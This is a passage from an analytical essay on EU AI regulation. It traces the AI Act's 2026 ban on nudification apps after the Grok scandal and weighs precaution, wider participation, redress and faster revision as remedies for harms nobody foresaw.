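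The political response began quickly. On 8 January, *Grok's AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) reported that liberal members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission's president. A week later, MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported that 57 members from several parties wanted a ban on such apps. The Commission is supposed to review the list of bans every year, but it had missed the first review, due the previous August. In March, it told members who had asked about the apps that existing EU law did not ban them, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

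The Parliament and Council signed the amending law on 8 July, and the bans took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The signing came about six months after the scandal, and companies had to comply eleven months after it.

That is fast for EU legislation, but the timing was lucky. The Commission had proposed its package of amendments on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the scandal, so legislators could add the bans to a bill already under discussion instead of starting a new one. Even then, Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* describes disagreement among members over whether to include an explicit ban.

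The harm was also unusually easy to recognise, because victims could see the images and almost nobody defended them in public. An app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of women into fake nudes in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*, the members asking for a ban pointed to tools that were already freely available.

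The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. But the legislators who wrote the original list could have known about the harm. The case therefore shows that the EU can amend the list within a year when a harm is obvious, but it provides little evidence about harms nobody can foresee. For a subtle harm, most of the delay would probably come before anyone proposed a ban.

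International criticism led Grok's developer, xAI, to introduce restrictions in mid-January, sooner than the law did. But a company can reverse a voluntary restriction, whereas breaking the new bans can cost a large company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans are also better suited to a changing technology than a simple list of forbidden products. Under the conditions quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider can break the law even if its system has another purpose, provided that such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so if users find a new way round a filter, the provider has to respond without waiting for another amendment. However, this flexibility applies only to a kind of harm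 that legislators have named.

### A more truly risk-based law

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar whom Amodio cites, agrees with her that much of the Act's risk management consists of reducing risks in categories that legislators have already chosen. But Ebers thinks the remedy is a law that is more truly risk-based. Regulators would base the categories on evidence instead of political bargaining, weigh benefits against risks, judge a system by its own danger rather than by the sector that uses it, and correct wrong classifications. The Commission could do some of this through guidelines and its existing powers to amend parts of the Act.

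Amodio and Ebers even disagree about what the Act contains. Amodio describes its framework as emphasising cost–benefit analysis, while Ebers criticises it for lacking a proper analysis of risks and benefits. Ebers's reading is closer to the text of Article 9.

Ebers's proposals would help most with ordinary risk. If records showed that one kind of hiring tool rarely caused harm and another often did, regulators could shift their attention to the second. The same approach could backfire under ignorance, because a new use of AI has no record. A regulator who waits for evidence before imposing strict duties would leave it lightly regulated when people know least about it. Ebers recognises unknown risks as a limitation of risk-based regulation and accepts that other rules usually need to complement it, but this leaves open which rules would help.

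### Four remedies under ignorance

Precaution, wider participation, redress and faster revision all have supporters, but they act at different times:

| Remedy | What it can do about a harm nobody has thought of | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Limit how many people the harm reaches before someone notices it | People lose or wait for the benefits of safe systems |
| Wider participation | Find someone outside the company who already knows about the danger | Time and money, and decisions may become harder to reach |
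| Redress after harm | Compensate some victims and give companies a reason to look harder | The harm happens first, and money cannot repair all of it |
| Faster revision | Shorten the time between discovering the harm and changing the rules | Companies find it harder to plan, and legislators can weaken protection quickly too |

### Precaution

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a plausible harm before they have full proof. The EU's treaties have included it in environmental policy since the 1990s, and Amodio notes that the Court of Justice treats it as a general principle of EU law.

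In its strictest form, the precautionary principle requires a developer to prove that a system is safe. Nobody can prove that a system is safe from harms that no one has thought of, so a regulator who applied the strict form consistently would have to ban every new system, including those that make people safer.

A milder form limits the scale of a release. Suppose the ranking tool has a flaw that wrongly excludes 1% of applicants, and someone notices it after three months. If a million people apply in that time, the tool wrongly excludes 10,000 of them, compared with 200 if the regulator allows only 20,000 applications. The limit reduces the harm even though nobody knew about the flaw when the regulator set it.

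But a small trial also makes the flaw harder to find. If 200 victims are spread across dozens of employers, nobody may see a pattern, and the regulator may lift the limit because the trial went well. Amodio raises a similar problem with regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that the Act provides for. Some harms appear only after wider or longer use, so she warns against treating a successful trial as a guarantee of safety.

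Precaution can lead to deaths as well as financial costs. On surface streets, Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A precautionary rule that moved 10 million miles of such travel from Waymo to human drivers would cause about 31 extra injury crashes. Howell is right that regulators should count what people lose when a system stays off the market.

Howell's position allows some precaution. In the AEI article, Howell accepts stopping a release in the face of genuine catastrophe, once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The article leaves this point to judgement, so regulators would still have to decide how much evidence of a possible catastrophe is enough. Supporters of precaution face much the same problem.

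### Wider participation

Participation helps when someone outside the official assessment knows about a danger. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of north-west England, and the British government restricted sales of sheep. Officials expected the contamination to drop within about three weeks, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, but the soils on the hills were acidic and peaty.

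Wynne, the sociologist who also studied the mistakes over CFCs, found that the scientists had neglected the farmers' knowledge of the land and their animals. In one experiment, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive there, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

For AI, Amodio draws attention to the workers who label data and moderate content. They work closely with AI systems but rarely have any authority over them. Asking them what goes wrong would be fairly easy, though workers who fear for their jobs may not answer honestly.

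Participation helps less with harms that nobody has recognised yet. If ten supermarkets start using the same hiring tool next month, an applicant can't report today that all ten will reject her. Participants may also agree that a harm exists but disagree about whether to accept it, so a regulator still has to decide. Paying participants for their time also adds to the cost of regulation.

### Redress after harm

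Someone who has been harmed may care more about compensation than about whether the company foresaw the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, responds to this with strict liability, under which a victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not that the company was careless. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that the directive now expressly covers software and AI. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

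This seems well suited to unforeseen harms, but under the directive a company can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. When this defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss, though member states can remove the defence in some circumstances.

The directive also covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination or lost income alone does not qualify, so a job applicant whom a ranking tool keeps off every shortlist has to rely on equality or data-protection law.

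In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these other claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which left a gap for people trying to prove discrimination. But claims under the proposal would still have required fault, so it would have done little about a harm that a careful company could not have foreseen.

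Howell hopes that insurance can cover what risk management misses, but insurers need much of the same missing knowledge to set premiums. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that major insurers want to exclude AI from their policies because they have too little data and losses could be unusually correlated. Clyde & Co warns that a single defect could cause large losses for many policyholders at once.

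Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for €100,000 each. If 1% of them make separate claims in a year, it pays €1 million. If one faulty update affects them all, it pays €100 million. The insurer could charge enough to survive the second case, but then many customers might not buy. The parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner warns in Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* that this could hurt small European companies in particular.

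Some specialist insurers do offer cover, and AI Central describes a policy that requires customers to comply with governance rules. That requirement gives companies a reason to be careful, but it relies on the risk management that Howell considers inadequate. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025) predicts that the EU's new rules will help insurers assess AI in some respects but also create problems, including moral hazard, where insured companies take less care because someone else will pay.

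Redress works best for harms that are visible, limited and possible to compensate, such as damage to a car. No payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to compensation.

### Faster revision

The EU took eleven months to bring a new ban into effect, while California took six days to stop Waymo's freeway service after cars entered a construction site. California's regulator could move quickly because it only had to suspend one company's permission, while the EU was changing the law for everyone.

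EU legislators could reduce the difference by letting the Commission ban a practice, with the ban ending after six months unless the Parliament and Council confirmed it. With that power, the Commission could have acted against Grok in January. Someone would still have had to notice the images first, and a subtler harm would take just as long to discover.

This speed would leave companies with less certainty. A developer might spend two years on a product and suddenly lose its market because of an early report that turned out to be wrong. Giving officials such a power would also reduce the elected Parliament's control over which technologies people may use.

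Revision can also weaken the rules. The law that banned the intimate images also delayed the duties for ranking tools by sixteen months. In the European Parliament's announcement, Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the negotiations, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". A faster procedure would have let a majority pass the delay sooner.
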